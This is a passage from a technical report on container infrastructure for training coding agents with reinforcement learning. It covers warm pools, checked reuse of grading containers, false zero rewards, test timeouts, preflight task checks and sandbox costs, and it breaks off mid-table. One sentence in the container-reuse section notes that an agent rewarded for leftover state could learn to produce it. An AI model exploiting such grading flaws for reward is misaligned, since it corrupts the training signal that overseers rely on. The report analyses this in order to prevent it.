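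### Why three pairs can't settle the question

The experiment was too small to detect the speed-up that a warm pool could realistically provide. The share of learner time spent acquiring grading containers fell by four percentage points, or about 6.4 seconds of an average 160.7-second step. The real saving could be smaller if the learner then had to wait for something else, and the share spent running tests did rise by 2.2 points, which may reflect such a wait. Yan and colleagues calculate that three pairs could reliably detect only a change of at least about 39 seconds, or 24% of a step.

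An inconclusive result was therefore likely even if the pool saved the full 6.4 seconds. The confidence interval implies that the difference between paired runs had a standard deviation of about 12 seconds. With that standard deviation, the experiment would need around 30 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6.4-second saving. The estimate comes from only three pairs, so the number needed could easily be half or twice that.

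If the 6.4-second saving per step were real, 25 steps would finish about 160 seconds sooner, saving 0.7 GPU-hours on 16 GPUs. The pool reserved about 400 extra vCPU-hours, so whether it pays off depends on the relative prices of CPU and GPU time. Faster grading might also help by freeing rollout slots sooner, which this estimate leaves out.

Goyal and colleagues at LinkedIn found a much larger benefit. Their reinforcement learning workload finished 10.8 times as fast with reused warm GPU containers as with a new container for every job. But the jobs lasted only 1.5 to 4 seconds, at most two GPUs were available, and each new container had to wait for an earlier one to be deleted. In further tests on CPUs, the speed-up for the reinforcement learning workload fell below 1.1 times once jobs lasted more than about 200 seconds. The average agent in *LEGO-RL* worked for 840 seconds, so a warm start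 would matter far less there.

Agent Sandbox's developers saw the same problem on a smaller scale. They ran eight 15-second rollouts for each of ten tasks, first with a small pool and then with one that had a container ready for every rollout. The larger pool cut the time for the slowest requests from 9 seconds to 6, but the total time hardly changed because the cap on simultaneous rollouts still limited it.

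### Keeping fewer containers waiting

A shorter idle timeout would remove much of the waste. Yan and colleagues replayed recorded training runs through the pool's code with a timeout of 300 seconds instead of 2,100. A ready container was still available for 94.5% to 97.7% of gradings, and idle time fell by about half. The same reduction in idle time across the three pairs would lower the pool's total reservation from about 2.5 times the on-demand level to about 1.7 times.

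These hit rates are probably a little optimistic. In replays of the original setting, containers were ready 1.8 to 3.5 percentage points more often than in the real runs. The replays also leave out the pacing of creation requests and keep every rollout's timing fixed, although changing grading times would affect when later rollouts start.

Short timeouts also worked better in LinkedIn's simulations. With a 22-second container start, timeouts of 60 to 120 seconds used between 48% and 68% of the capacity of a pool kept permanently at its maximum size, and the median request took at most 0.27 seconds longer. A 900-second timeout without a limit on idle containers used more capacity than the permanent pool, because it kept every extra container started during a burst.

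Timeouts are a crude guide to demand for containers, and the next tasks are often known in advance. Agent Sandbox has a component that starts containers for upcoming batches and removes them once no current batch needs them. In Amazon's experiment, 128 rollouts in progress would make up 16 complete groups, one per task. Keeping two containers for each of those tasks would reserve 64 vCPUs instead of 352. The 64 is a rough lower estimate because groups overlap and containers take time to start, but it suggests that following the task schedule could save more than adjusting the timeout.

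### Resetting a used grading container

Besides using warm pools and snapshots, a training system can avoid starting a new container by keeping a grading container after its tests finish and reusing it for another patch to the same task. This is less risky than reusing a rollout container, because the agent never had a shell in the grading container. But the tests run the agent's code, so a patch can still leave behind packages, files in the home directory or processes that a git reset doesn't remove.

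Other platforms limit reuse in different ways. Huang and colleagues describe DeepSeek's pool of reusable containers for short jobs that don't need to keep state, such as compiling a program. The pool cleans up on a best-effort basis, and software-engineering tasks get their own containers. LinkedIn stops all of a job's processes before reusing its container and deletes the container if it can't confirm that they have stopped. It keeps installed packages so that the same user's next job starts faster, but doing this would be a mistake in grading.

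Yan and colleagues use *checked reuse*.

1. When a grading container starts, its command server records a baseline of the state that tests had been seen to change. This includes repository settings, package records, selected system and home files, environment variables, the time zone and running processes.
2. After each grading, Sandman compares the container with the baseline and restores whatever has changed.
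3. Sandman checks the container again and deletes it if anything still differs.
4. A container that passes returns to the pool. Sandman allows at most eight reuses.

Recording the baseline takes 0.4 to 0.8 seconds, and a typical check takes 0.23 to 0.51 seconds. The checks run after grading, so they delay the next patch only if it needs that container immediately.

### How well the checks work

To test the checks, the team graded 787 patches for 86 tasks under each method. It used real patches and planted leftovers that would affect the next grading. A plain reset with git produced 64 wrong outcomes, and checked reuse produced none.

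Sixty of the 64 errors were in gradings that followed planted leftovers, where the plain reset failed every time, so git alone can't undo this kind of damage. The other four came from the remaining 727 gradings. That rate, about 0.6%, is a better estimate of how often ordinary patches cause such errors. If leftover state ever earned an agent a reward during training, the agent could learn to produce it more often.

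Although there were no errors in 86 tasks, the team estimates that the error rate could still be as high as 3.4% of tasks (the 95% upper bound). By default, the checks skip shared memory and files deep inside installed packages, and they never cover directory permissions.

A check can't repair a container that was faulty when its baseline was recorded. One new container had an unexplained problem with pytest, and Sandman reused it three times, which led to four wrong scores of zero. Sandman now also retires a container if its verdict contradicts an earlier one for the same patch and tests. In a replay of 69,812 gradings, this rule caught two of three faulty containers early but also retired three healthy ones because of flaky tests. A stricter rule retired 135 healthy containers.

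How often a container can be reused depends heavily on the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, Sandman had to use a fresh container after only 8 of 64,199 checks. On SWE-Gym, it had to after 593 of 2,505 (23.7%), mostly because tests had rebuilt compiled files or changed package records. If each check failed independently at that rate, a container would grade about 3.9 patches before Sandman replaced it, compared with nearly nine on SWE-bench Verified. A team should measure how often checks fail on its own tasks before building a reuse system.

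Agent Sandbox offers a riskier form of reuse, in which it resets a sandbox after one agent rollout and uses it for the next. The reset restores the repository, stops processes and clears temporary files, but by default it doesn't check installed packages or git settings. Its developers call the feature experimental and warn that a contaminated sandbox can bias rewards without any visible error. In their test of 2,000 rollouts, reuse cut the total time from 944 seconds to 416. However, the rollouts did no work, so nearly all of that time was container handling.

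### Fewer new containers, but more waiting ones

Yan and colleagues compared checked reuse with a warm pool that used each container once. In three pairs of 40-step runs, reuse reduced the number of containers created per grading by 29%, with a 95% interval of 22% to 36%. Steps were 3.0 seconds longer with reuse, but the interval of −15.5 to +21.6 seconds includes zero.

The team also repeated 3,646 gradings from reused containers in fresh ones, and the verdicts agreed for 3,642. Three of the four disagreements came from one container with an unexplained pytest fault, and the fourth from a flaky test. However, none of the tasks was known to be sensitive to leftover state, so this experiment can't show that the checks were necessary.

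The reduction is only 29%, even though a container can serve nine gradings, probably in part because patches from a group often arrive close together and several need containers at the same time. By the time those containers are free, there may be no more patches for that task.

The 29% reduction also starts from a high baseline, because a warm pool creates containers that it never uses. In a shorter test of the grading system, a pool with reuse created 891 containers for 789 gradings and never used 450 of them. Creating one container on demand for each grading would have required 789.

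Reuse doesn't save processor time, because a container keeps its cores reserved while it waits for the next patch. In replays of eight recorded workloads, reuse used 2% to 60% more container-hours than a single-use warm pool, and creating containers on demand used the fewest. Reuse therefore makes most sense on a cluster that has spare cores but creates containers slowly.

### The six pre-registered pairs

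The longest experiment measured how well the trained models performed. Before launching it, the team wrote down the design, the main outcome to measure and the rules for interpreting the results. Six pairs of runs trained for 150 steps each, with 64 rollouts in progress at a time. One run in each pair used the original grading system, and the other used three changes together.

- A check of the training tasks removed 3 of 89. Two of those accepted an empty patch as correct, and the third failed its check with network access blocked.
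- Grading used a capped warm pool with checked reuse.
- The pool's containers required an authentication token.

Each final model attempted 112 held-out tasks eight times. The models trained with the package solved 46.1% on average, 2.33 percentage points less than the 48.4% solved by the others. The model trained with the package did worse in five pairs and tied in one.

The 95% interval, −4.22 to −0.43 points, excludes zero, but a second test gave a p-value of 0.0625, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. This p-value is the probability that random signs would produce a result at least this one-sided. Five non-zero differences have 32 possible combinations of signs, and two of them are as extreme as the observed one, so the p-value could not have been lower. The result is concerning, but chance remains a plausible explanation.

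Even if the difference is real, the experiment can't show that reuse caused it, because all three changes happened together. The removed tasks had supplied 2.5% of the graded results in the original runs, so the two sets of models trained on different data. The capped pool also delayed many grades, and this could have changed which groups reached the learner first and how stale they were.

Wrong verdicts from reused containers seem an unlikely cause. The team used fresh containers to repeat every grading done in a reused container and 30% of those done in unused containers. Only four verdicts differed, all involving flaky tests.

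The delays came from the pool's limit of 32 containers, of which at most 16 could be ready and unused. With 86 tasks, at least 70 had no container ready at any moment, and about half of the gradings had to wait for a new one. The earlier warm-pool experiment had room for two ready containers per task, or 176 in total.

The pool would have been too small even with a perfect choice of tasks. Sixty-four rollouts make eight groups of eight, so its 16 containers allow two per group. If a whole group finishes together, two patches can be graded immediately and six have to wait. The pool also refilled slowly, and idle containers for the wrong tasks counted towards the limit of 32. As a result, acquiring grading containers took about three times as much learner time as it did without the pool.

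Testing reuse alone would require the same tasks and authentication in both runs, and a pool large enough to avoid these queues. It would also require more than six pairs to reliably detect a difference smaller than roughly 2.6 percentage points, if pairs varied as much as they did in this experiment.

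## How do slow or failed gradings distort the reward?

When grading fails, a correct patch can receive a reward of zero. This *false zero* changes the advantages of the other rollouts in the group and often trains the policy away from a solution that works. Many trainers retry the grading or exclude the rollout from the update, but they must first detect the failure, and a test that times out or can't reach the network can look exactly like a wrong answer.

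### One false zero in a group of eight

The table shows advantages calculated with the GRPO formula for a group of eight patches, in which one correct patch wrongly gets a reward of zero. Each cell gives the advantage before and after the error.

| Correct patches | Affected patch | Other correct patches | Failed patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 → 0 | – | −0.38 → 0 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 → −0.38 | +1.73 → +2.65 | −0.58 → −0.38 |
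| 4 of 8 | +1.00 → −0.77 | +1.00 → +1.29 | −1.00 → −0.77 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 → −2.65 | 0 → +0.38 | – |

If a group has two correct patches and six incorrect ones, and a slow or failed grading marks one of the correct patches as incorrect, training makes that patch less likely when it should make it more likely. The other correct patch gets too much credit, and the six incorrect ones are penalized too little. If the misgraded patch was the group's only correct one, the group provides no training signal.

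The last row shows the most harmful case. All eight patches are correct, so the group should have no effect on training, but the update strongly discourages one of them. Fully solved groups also become more common as the policy improves. In the OpenHands run of *LEGO-RL*, the share of groups with eight equal rewards rose from 44.7% in the first epoch to 51.4% in the last, because the policy solved more tasks on all eight attempts.

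Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large language model trained partly on coding tasks, describes an advantage that only subtracts the group's mean. With that formula, the affected patch in the last row gets −0.875, which is 1.75 times the penalty for a failure in an evenly split group. Dividing by the standard deviation raises that ratio to 2.65.

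A zero from a failed grading does no harm if the patch was wrong anyway. It also does no direct harm if all eight gradings fail together, because the policy learns nothing from equal rewards. *Code-A1* (2026), which trains one model to write code and another to write tests, relies on this. Its trainer tries a failed execution up to five times, waiting 60 seconds between attempts, and then assigns zero. That is reasonable when the whole sandbox service is down, but not when only one of eight gradings fails, because the rewards may then differ. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) similarly adds some errors to individual test results and others to a whole group at once in its experiments.

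### Zero, retry, resample or drop

A trainer that recognises a failed grading has three alternatives to scoring it zero.

- It can *retry*, which means grading the same patch again in a new container. This keeps the agent's work, but the trajectory gets staler and the rest of its group may have to wait.
- It can *resample*, which means running the agent on the task again. This restores a full group at the cost of another complete rollout.
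- It can *drop* the rollout and compare the remaining ones with each other. In a group with two correct patches, losing one of them leaves the other with an advantage of +2.45 and the six failures with −0.41. These are close to the distorted values in the table, but the learner no longer pushes against the lost patch.

Amazon's trainer retries failures it classifies as infrastructure problems and resamples if the retries produce no verdict. A patch scores zero if it fails the tests or still doesn't apply after the grader has reverted the image's own edits.

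Retrying only when grading produces no verdict seems like the right rule. If a trainer also repeated every failed test run, a wrong patch could pass an unreliable test on the second or third attempt, replacing false zeros with false passes.

### How long should the tests be allowed to run?

DeepSWE's trainer stopped tests after five minutes, while the official SWE-bench evaluation allows 30. Together AI chose the shorter limit to speed up training and scored timeouts as zero. The trainer also ran only a selected sample of each task's tests, which saves time but can miss a patch that breaks something else.

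When a program hangs, stopping the tests after five minutes instead of 30 avoids about nine updates of staleness at the pace of Amazon's learner.

A correct patch gets a zero if its tests run past the time limit. Together AI doesn't report how often this happened. In the *LEGO-RL* timings, between 1% and 10% of test runs took more than five minutes, although some of those may have been hanging programs that deserved a zero.

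Amazon's team accidentally applied the same five-minute limit. One grader didn't specify a time limit, so the command server cut off the tests at its default of 300 seconds. Yan and colleagues found that reference patches, the human developers' own fixes, passed again with a limit of 1,800 seconds. The mistake didn't affect the SWE-bench Verified campaigns, which had already used 1,800 seconds. Amazon's system now does not grade unless a time limit is set.

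A test suite that always exceeds the time limit wastes rollouts, because every attempt at the task scores zero. A suite that takes about as long as the limit is probably worse for learning, because whether a correct patch passes depends on how busy its machine is. Some correct patches then score zero while others in the same group pass. Setting each task's limit to a few times what the reference patch needs would avoid most of both problems.

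Time limits on container start-up can also prevent a verdict. In a check of 280 tasks, nine had no verdict because their containers were not ready within the 120 seconds allowed, which included the image pull. Amazon now sets this limit separately for each job.

### The same patch under different conditions

The grading container's configuration can also affect the verdict. Yan and colleagues graded the reference patches of all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks under 16 combinations of eight settings, twice each. The settings were processor quota, number of usable cores, memory, network access, user account, shared memory, time zone and the seed for Python's hash function. Testing all 256 combinations would have taken 16 times as long. The 16 combinations are enough to measure each setting's own effect, but not always enough to identify which two settings interact.

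Fifteen reference patches passed or failed depending on the settings, 11 because of network access and four because of processor limits. Two others always failed because of their container images, and two had unreliable tests. In SWE-Gym, the results for 115 of 2,401 tasks (4.8%) depended on the conditions, though four of those differences may be noise between repeated runs.

Under the wrong settings, every rollout of such a task usually scores zero, which wastes the compute. The damage is greater if containers for the same task have different settings. In one of Amazon's checks, all six pods labelled as having no network access could reach the internet, because the component that created them hadn't installed the block. Sandman now checks the actual network access, memory, processor limits and several other settings inside each grading container before the tests start.

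Most verdicts are much less fragile. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* reran 1,929 old evaluations three times with four processor cores and three times with a quarter of one core. Only two evaluations, both of the same task, varied between repeats or changed with less processor time. Another 23 produced verdicts that differed from the originals. Nine of those involved tests that fetch a web page, which the isolated containers couldn't reach. Rebuilding the images changed 16 verdicts, or 0.83%. None of the main runs timed out, so the result doesn't show that slow processors are harmless under a tight time limit.

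Resource limits can also change what the agent manages to do before grading. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic measured this by running the same Claude model under six resource settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks in a command-line environment. In the strictest setting, each container got exactly the processor time and memory that the benchmark recommends, and the system killed any container that exceeded them.

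| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount as a hard limit | 5.8% | baseline |
| Up to three times as much | 2.1% | no clear change |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Tripling the memory limit removed almost two-thirds of the errors, but the success rate barely changed because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Above that level, success rose faster than errors fell because agents could use approaches that need more memory. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points.

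Anthropic recommends reserving some memory for each container and setting a higher limit at which the system kills it, which leaves room for short peaks. Sandman sets the reservation and the limit to the same value, which leaves no such room, although its usual 8 GiB is enough for most tasks. The study covers only evaluation. In training, the limits would also affect which strategies earn rewards, so a policy trained with little memory might learn to avoid tools that use a lot of it.

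### Checking the tasks before training

Amazon's *preflight check* catches many bad tasks before a run. It uses the run's settings to grade the reference patch, which must pass, and an empty patch, which must fail. Each patch must get the right result twice in new containers, and the check stops at the first wrong result.

This uses 0.06 to 0.14 pod-hours per task, or about 5 to 12 pod-hours for 88 tasks. That is 4% to 9% of the sandbox time in one of Amazon's 25-step runs with new grading containers. Later runs with the same tasks and settings can reuse the result.

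The empty patch, which is meant to catch false passes, exposed two of the three tasks that Amazon removed before its longest experiment. Amazon had already trained on both in its fourth campaign, and stricter tests later showed that 19% to 23% of their passing rewards were wrong. These wrong rewards made up 0.31% to 0.37% of all rewards in the campaign, so the overall damage was probably small.

*Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes a sweep of 14,601 environments before training, which creates each sandbox and checks its initial state. The sweep retries errors that look temporary and removes environments that fail consistently. In one collection, TMax, 6.9% of the environments were invalid, mostly because they failed the initial-state check. In *LEGO-RL*, about 2.5% of the inspected tasks had grading code that applied the reference patch incorrectly.

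A grader can pass a preflight check and still reject correct patches that differ from the reference. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* tested a grader that had no network access and only the packages that the reference patch needed. All 11 reference patches passed, but the grader rejected 6 of 15 other patches that the benchmark had accepted. All six passed once the grader had the packages they used. The study chose these tasks because they seemed likely to cause the problem, so 6 in 15 is not a typical error rate. In a broader sample, where the study only switched off the network, there were no failures among the 59 patches whose grading this could have affected.

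Some false zeros come from the tests themselves and would occur even on a machine that never slowed down or failed. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) traces them to individual checks, such as one that requires the exact wording of an error message the issue never mentions. The preflight check can't find this problem because the reference patch always contains the right wording.

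### How often sandboxes failed

Yan and colleagues estimated how often Amazon's agents could start in a working sandbox. For the first three campaigns, they subtracted the logged failures from the number of attempts. For campaign D, they counted the starts that obtained a pod.

| Campaign | Runs | Attempts | Successful attempts | With one retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 81,102 | 99.73% | 99.98% |
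| B | 16 | 42,409 | 96.98% | 99.65% |
| C | 35 | 453,155 | 91.16% | at least 96.69% |
| D | 39 | 1,036,028 | 69.5% obtained a pod | – |

Unreachable admission webhooks caused nearly all the failures in C. In B, pods waiting to be scheduled stalled eight runs, and the team never established why.

The figure for D makes the service look worse than it usually was. Twelve of the 39 runs had admission problems, and because each retry counted as a new start, those 12 runs produced about 52% of all recorded starts. In the other 27 runs, 99.7% of starts obtained a pod.

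These figures count agents starting work, so they don't give the share of patches that lost their grade. But grading containers go through the same admission webhooks, so an outage would affect them too. If gradings failed independently at 8.84%, the failure rate for attempts in campaign C, and the trainer scored each failure as zero, 52% of groups of eight would contain at least one such zero. Real outages hit many containers together, so fewer groups would be affected, but each would have more failed gradings.

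Failures can also happen inside a sandbox that started normally. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports that an audit of the coding model's early rollouts found at least one failure caused by the sandbox in about 16% of them. The team had been adjusting the training settings without fixing the reward curve. Nearly full disks were one cause of the failures. When the team reduced disk use from a peak of about 95% to roughly 60%, rollouts made invalid by timeouts fell from 6–7% to below 1%.

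### Filtering failures and repairing groups

*LEGO-RL* gives trajectories that end in an infrastructure failure a weight of zero and leaves them out when it calculates the group's advantages. This excluded 2.4% of trajectories with the OpenHands agent program, 6.4% with OpenCode and 7.1% with Claude Code. If failures were independent, a 7.1% rate would leave about 45% of groups of eight missing at least one trajectory.

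The two large-model trainers described in *GLM-5* and by Upstage repair such groups. Both record why each rollout failed and remove rollouts that failed because of the environment. If more than half of the group remains (at least five rollouts in a group of eight), the trainer repeats some of the valid ones to restore the group's original size. Otherwise, it drops the group.

Repeating trajectories keeps the batch size constant but can change the advantages. Suppose five valid rollouts remain and two passed. Without repeats, each pass gets an advantage of +1.22 and each failure −0.82. If the trainer repeats all three failures, the values become +1.73 and −0.58. If it repeats both passes and one failure, they become +1.00 and −1.00. The repeated trajectories also count twice in the update. Calculating the advantages from the five valid rollouts, as *LEGO-RL* does, avoids this variation.

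Failed rollouts can also distort evaluation scores. In one *LEGO-RL* run, task set-up was failing, and only 60 of 172 trajectories reached the tests. The validation reward fell from 0.556 to 0.150, which looked like a collapsed policy. In another experiment, four evaluations of the same starting model differed by up to 2.4 percentage points when lost rollouts counted as zero. Counting only the tasks that ran reduced the difference to 0.8 points.

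Training teams disagree about how to treat rollouts in which the agent runs out of turns or tokens. *LEGO-RL* keeps the test verdict because running out reflects how the policy behaves. DeepSWE excludes these rollouts, along with those where the agent runs out of time. Together AI argues that an agent may produce a correct patch by chance, not recognize it, and keep editing other files, and that rewarding this contributes to a later collapse in training. Its experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model supports excluding these rollouts, but doing so also removes the penalty for agents that never finish.

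Running out of memory is harder to classify. In one of Anthropic's Terminal-Bench examples, some models began by installing a large set of data-science packages, and the container ran out of memory before they had written any of the solution. Other models used only Python's standard library. If the trainer excludes such crashes as infrastructure failures, the policy never learns to choose the lighter approach. The other rollouts in the group can help identify the cause. If only the rollouts that installed the packages crashed, a reward of zero is probably fair, but if unrelated sandboxes on the same machine crashed too, the trainer should retry.

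## What do the machines that run the containers cost?

The machines that run the containers cost little compared with the GPUs. Amazon's team estimates that, at list prices, sandboxes cost 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the GPUs in three of its training campaigns. The extra machine time for a slow container is therefore cheap, but the delay is expensive if it leaves GPUs idle.

### Cores, memory and disk

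NVIDIA's early experiments needed about 512 cores, which came with the 16 GPU nodes at no extra cost. NVIDIA's goal is 4,096 rollouts per step. At the same rate of one core per rollout, running them all at once on those 16 nodes would take 256 cores per node, which may be more than the nodes have. For comparison, *VenusRL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a training system for agents, used servers with eight GPUs and 180 cores each.

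DeepSWE ran its containers on separate machines, each with about 200 cores and over 6 TB of local disk. The rLLM documentation lists machines of this size as a requirement for training DeepSWE. Five of them have about 1,000 cores in total, or about two for each of the run's 512 containers.

Together AI doesn't report what these machines cost. At the list price Amazon's team uses, about 5 cents per vCPU-hour, running 1,000 cores for all six days would cost about $7,100. That adds 77 cents to the cost of each of the run's roughly 9,200 H100-hours. The actual cost could be higher or lower, because the cluster grew and shrank with demand.

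DeepSeek fits far more sandboxes on its machines. One unit of DSec has about 30,000 cores and 250 TB of memory, and Huang and colleagues report that it runs up to 380,000 sandboxes at once. At that maximum, there are nearly 13 sandboxes per core and an average of about 660 MB of memory per sandbox.

### Why sandboxes reserve more than they use

A rollout container is almost idle while the model writes its next command. In traces that Yan and colleagues sampled from two of Amazon's campaigns, containers spent 74% to 91% of their lifetime waiting like this, and they kept their full reservation throughout.

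The reservation also has to cover the heaviest command the agent might run. *AgentCgroup* (2026), a study of how agents use operating-system resources, notes that a compiler may need gigabytes of memory while reading a file needs very little. Either could come next, so Sandman reserves 2 vCPUs and 8 GiB for most coding sandboxes from start to finish.

A sample of 198 of Amazon's sandbox pods used, on average, only 10.5% of their reserved CPU and 1.9% of their reserved memory. For a sandbox of the usual size, that would be about 0.2 vCPUs and 160 MB.

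Other teams found similar results. In DeepSeek's data, about 90% of sandboxes used at most 5% of their requested CPU on average. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports that a sandbox uses about 50 MB of memory when idle and 200 MB at peak. At 200 MB each, 512 sandboxes need about 100 GB, or 5% of the memory in a GPU server with 2 TB. The paper's sandboxes all used one general-purpose image, so large repositories with heavy builds may need more memory.

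Memory reservations limit Amazon's 192 GiB nodes to 21 sandboxes each. If those sandboxes matched the sample averages, a node running 21 of them would use about 4 of its 96 vCPUs and 3 GiB of its memory.

Part of this waste comes from the choice of machine. Another of Amazon's node types has 96 vCPUs and 384 GiB, so its memory and vCPUs would run out at about the same point. Whether that node is cheaper per sandbox depends on how much more it costs.

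### Overcommitting

*Overcommitting* a machine means allocating its sandboxes more resources in total than it has, on the assumption that they won't all need them at once. If demand exceeds what the machine has, a CPU shortage slows everything down, while a memory shortage may prevent new sandboxes from starting and may lead the kernel to kill running processes.

VenusRL overcommits both. It admits a new sandbox if the share of the machine's memory in use is below a threshold:

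T = 1 − α × (expected growth of running sandboxes + expected growth of the new one) / total memory

The factor α adds a safety margin. VenusRL estimates a new sandbox's memory growth from earlier sandboxes with the same template, and a running sandbox's growth from its recent memory use. If memory runs out anyway, VenusRL pauses all the sandboxes on the machine and moves the largest to another machine. Moving a sandbox takes about 2.7 seconds.

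With 400 GB of memory available for sandboxes, one machine could hold 100 of them when each reserved its full memory limit. Admitting sandboxes according to the memory they actually used raised this to 743, and sharing identical memory pages between them raised it to 905. Zhang and colleagues report a cost reduction of up to 89%, which matches the drop in machine cost per sandbox when a machine holds 905 sandboxes instead of 100.

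This is close to a best case because all the sandboxes in the test came from one template, which makes sharing easy. The published tests of command delays stopped at 512 sandboxes. At 905, the sandboxes would have been allotted 14 times as many processors as the machine has. That can work while most sandboxes are waiting for a model to respond, but running a test suite keeps the processor busy.

Huang and colleagues found that a chess program took 45.2% longer per step when other sandboxes put a 50% load on the machine. Giving the other work the lowest priority improved this by at most 3.4%, because each processor core runs two hardware threads and the low-priority work could still use the second one. When DeepSeek also kept unrelated work off that second thread, the slowdown fell to 17.3%.

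A similar slowdown could make a correct patch fail if its tests normally finish close to the time limit. DeepSWE's limit was five minutes. A test suite that takes four minutes on a quiet machine would still finish in time with a 17.3% slowdown, at 4.7 minutes, but would take 5.8 minutes with a 45.2% slowdown.

Most verdicts probably don't depend on processor speed. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* found that almost no verdicts changed when tests had only a quarter of a core, though the tests had no tight time limit. But overcommitting makes the available speed vary from minute to minute, so patches in the same group may be tested at different speeds.

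Sandman avoids the problem by never overcommitting. A reasonable compromise would be to overcommit the rollout containers, which are mostly idle, and give grading containers their full reservation while the tests run. DeepSeek's scheduler already separates time-sensitive work from other work, so a similar scheduler could treat grading as time-sensitive.

### Amazon's cost estimate

Yan and colleagues estimated the cost of sandboxes from list prices and recorded rollout times.

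1. Eight B200 GPUs cost $160.645 per hour, or $20.08 each. A CPU node with 96 vCPUs and 192 GiB costs $4.752. These are on-demand prices in Amazon's Mumbai region from October 2026.
2. A sandbox with 2 vCPUs and 8 GiB takes up 1/48 of the node's vCPUs, which costs $0.099 per hour, or 1/24 of its memory, which costs $0.198.
3. The campaigns used 3.30 to 3.75 sandbox-hours for every GPU-hour.
4. Multiplying these gives 1.6% to 1.8% of the GPU cost if the price is divided by vCPUs, and 3.3% to 3.7% if it is divided by memory.
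5. Adding 2% to 7% to the sandbox cost for repeated tests and evaluation gives the final range of 1.7% to 4.0%.

The upper end seems more realistic for this type of node because its memory fills up first. Even that may be slightly low, because only 21 sandboxes fit on a node. Each therefore costs at least $0.226 per hour, which would raise the estimate to between 3.8% and 4.5%.

The estimate also leaves out unused space on partly empty nodes, and it reflects Amazon's earlier trainer, which released rollout containers sooner than the current one does.

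Even so, the sandboxes cost little. In a run with 16 GPUs and 64 sandboxes, they cost $6 to $13 per hour in total, less than one B200. Amazon's 122 campaign runs used about 21,400 B200-hours, worth about $430,000 at list price. If the same percentages of GPU cost held for all four campaigns, the 3.13 million sandboxes would have cost between $7,300 and $17,200, or roughly a quarter to half a cent each.

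The percentage could be higher for other teams. DeepSWE ran up to eight containers per GPU, about twice Amazon's ratio, which would give 4% to 8% at Amazon's prices. The percentage would also double for a team that pays half the list price for GPUs but full price for CPU nodes.

Zhang and colleagues report that sandboxes made up more than 60% of non-GPU costs over three months in production. This is compatible with Amazon's estimate, since GPU costs are usually much larger than other costs.

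At these prices, the roughly 400 extra vCPU-hours that Amazon's warm pool uses per run would cost $20 to $40. If the pool really saved 6.4 seconds per step, the 0.7 GPU-hours saved would be worth about $14, so the pool would lose money unless it also sped up training by freeing rollout slots. The shorter idle timeout would reduce the extra cost to about $10 to $19, and the pool might then roughly break even.

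### A million rollouts, each 19 seconds slower

Graviet and colleagues at Daytona estimated how much machine time a slow sandbox system would waste in a large training run. For N rollouts that each take L seconds, excluding the model's own time, the number of worker-hours is

H = N × L / 3600

A *worker-hour* is one sandbox running for one hour. With 150 actions per rollout, L was 42.5 seconds for the slowest system and 23.4 seconds for the fastest, so the slowest needs 5,316 more worker-hours than the fastest for a million rollouts.

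At Amazon's list price, 5,316 hours of a sandbox with 2 vCPUs cost about $530. Dividing the price by memory instead of by vCPUs, with 8 GiB per sandbox, gives about $1,050. Those amounts would rent one B200 for 26 to 52 hours. By comparison, a million rollouts would take tens of thousands of B200-hours if they used GPUs at the rate of Amazon's campaigns.

The projection excludes GPU time, so it can't show what happens if the GPUs have to wait. The table adds GPU time for a run with 16 B200s, 64 rollout slots and 32 rollouts per update.

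| Effect of the extra 19.1 seconds per rollout | Cost per million rollouts |
|---|---|
| Sandboxes run longer, but the GPUs stay busy | $530–1,050 |
| GPUs lack work because the rollout slots are occupied | about $27,000 |
| All 16 GPUs wait 19.1 seconds before every update | about $53,000 |

In the second case, the same 64 slots need 83 more hours to finish a million rollouts, and the team has to rent the GPUs for that time too. In the third, 31,250 updates each take 19.1 seconds longer, which adds 166 hours. The last two figures cover only the GPUs. Both are upper limits because much of the delay can overlap with other work, as it did for rollout containers in Amazon's traces.

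The second case also costs little to avoid. If an average rollout lasts 840 seconds, as in *LEGO-RL*, adding one or two slots to the 64 can offset an extra 19.1 seconds, for at most 40 cents per hour. More slots don't help when every update waits for a slow container, so that is the delay worth spending money to shorten.

Having too few sandboxes is much more expensive than having a few too many. In a VenusRL test on 32 GPUs, training throughput fell to 81% of normal with 320 sandboxes and to 51% with 256. The 64 additional sandboxes would cost about $6 per hour at Amazon's prices, while the throughput lost without them equals the work of almost ten GPUs. Overcommitting is probably most valuable to teams with a fixed number of CPU machines, because it lets them run enough sandboxes to keep their GPUs busy.

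## Can training do without task containers?

Several teams have trained coding agents without task containers, and the resulting models score about as well as those trained with containers. SWE-MiniSandbox still runs real tests but isolates each task with lighter tools. SWE-World uses language models to predict what programs and tests would do, and the Dockerless verifier uses a model to judge the finished patch. SWE-World and Dockerless save the work of building an environment for every task, but they need extra GPU time and get far more rewards wrong.

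### Real tests in a lighter sandbox

A container combines several Linux features, and SWE-MiniSandbox uses only some of them. It prepares each task once, before training.

1. It creates a Python virtual environment, a directory that holds one project's packages and borrows the Python interpreter from a shared installation.
2. It downloads the repository, installs the dependencies and checks that the tests pass with the reference patch.
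3. It packs the repository and the virtual environment into compressed archives.

When a rollout begins, it builds a sandbox from the archives.

1. It creates a mount namespace, which gives the sandbox its own arrangement of directories.
2. It makes some system directories and the shared Python installations visible inside a private directory, then unpacks the archives there.
3. It calls chroot, which makes the private directory the top of the file system, so ordinary file paths can't reach anything outside it.

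A typical virtual environment takes about 100 MB. *SWE-MiniSandbox* reports using 13.5 GB of storage for SWE-smith, compared with 295 GB for container images, and 89 GB for SWE-bench Verified, compared with 605 GB. The two SWE-smith totals may not cover the same tasks, because the developers kept only the roughly 20,000 of 50,000 tasks that passed the reference-patch check with the default installation commands.

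They then trained three small models on 1,600 SWE-smith tasks, with 128 sandboxes running at a time. The last three rows show the models' scores on SWE-bench Verified before and after reinforcement learning.

| | Containers | SWE-MiniSandbox |
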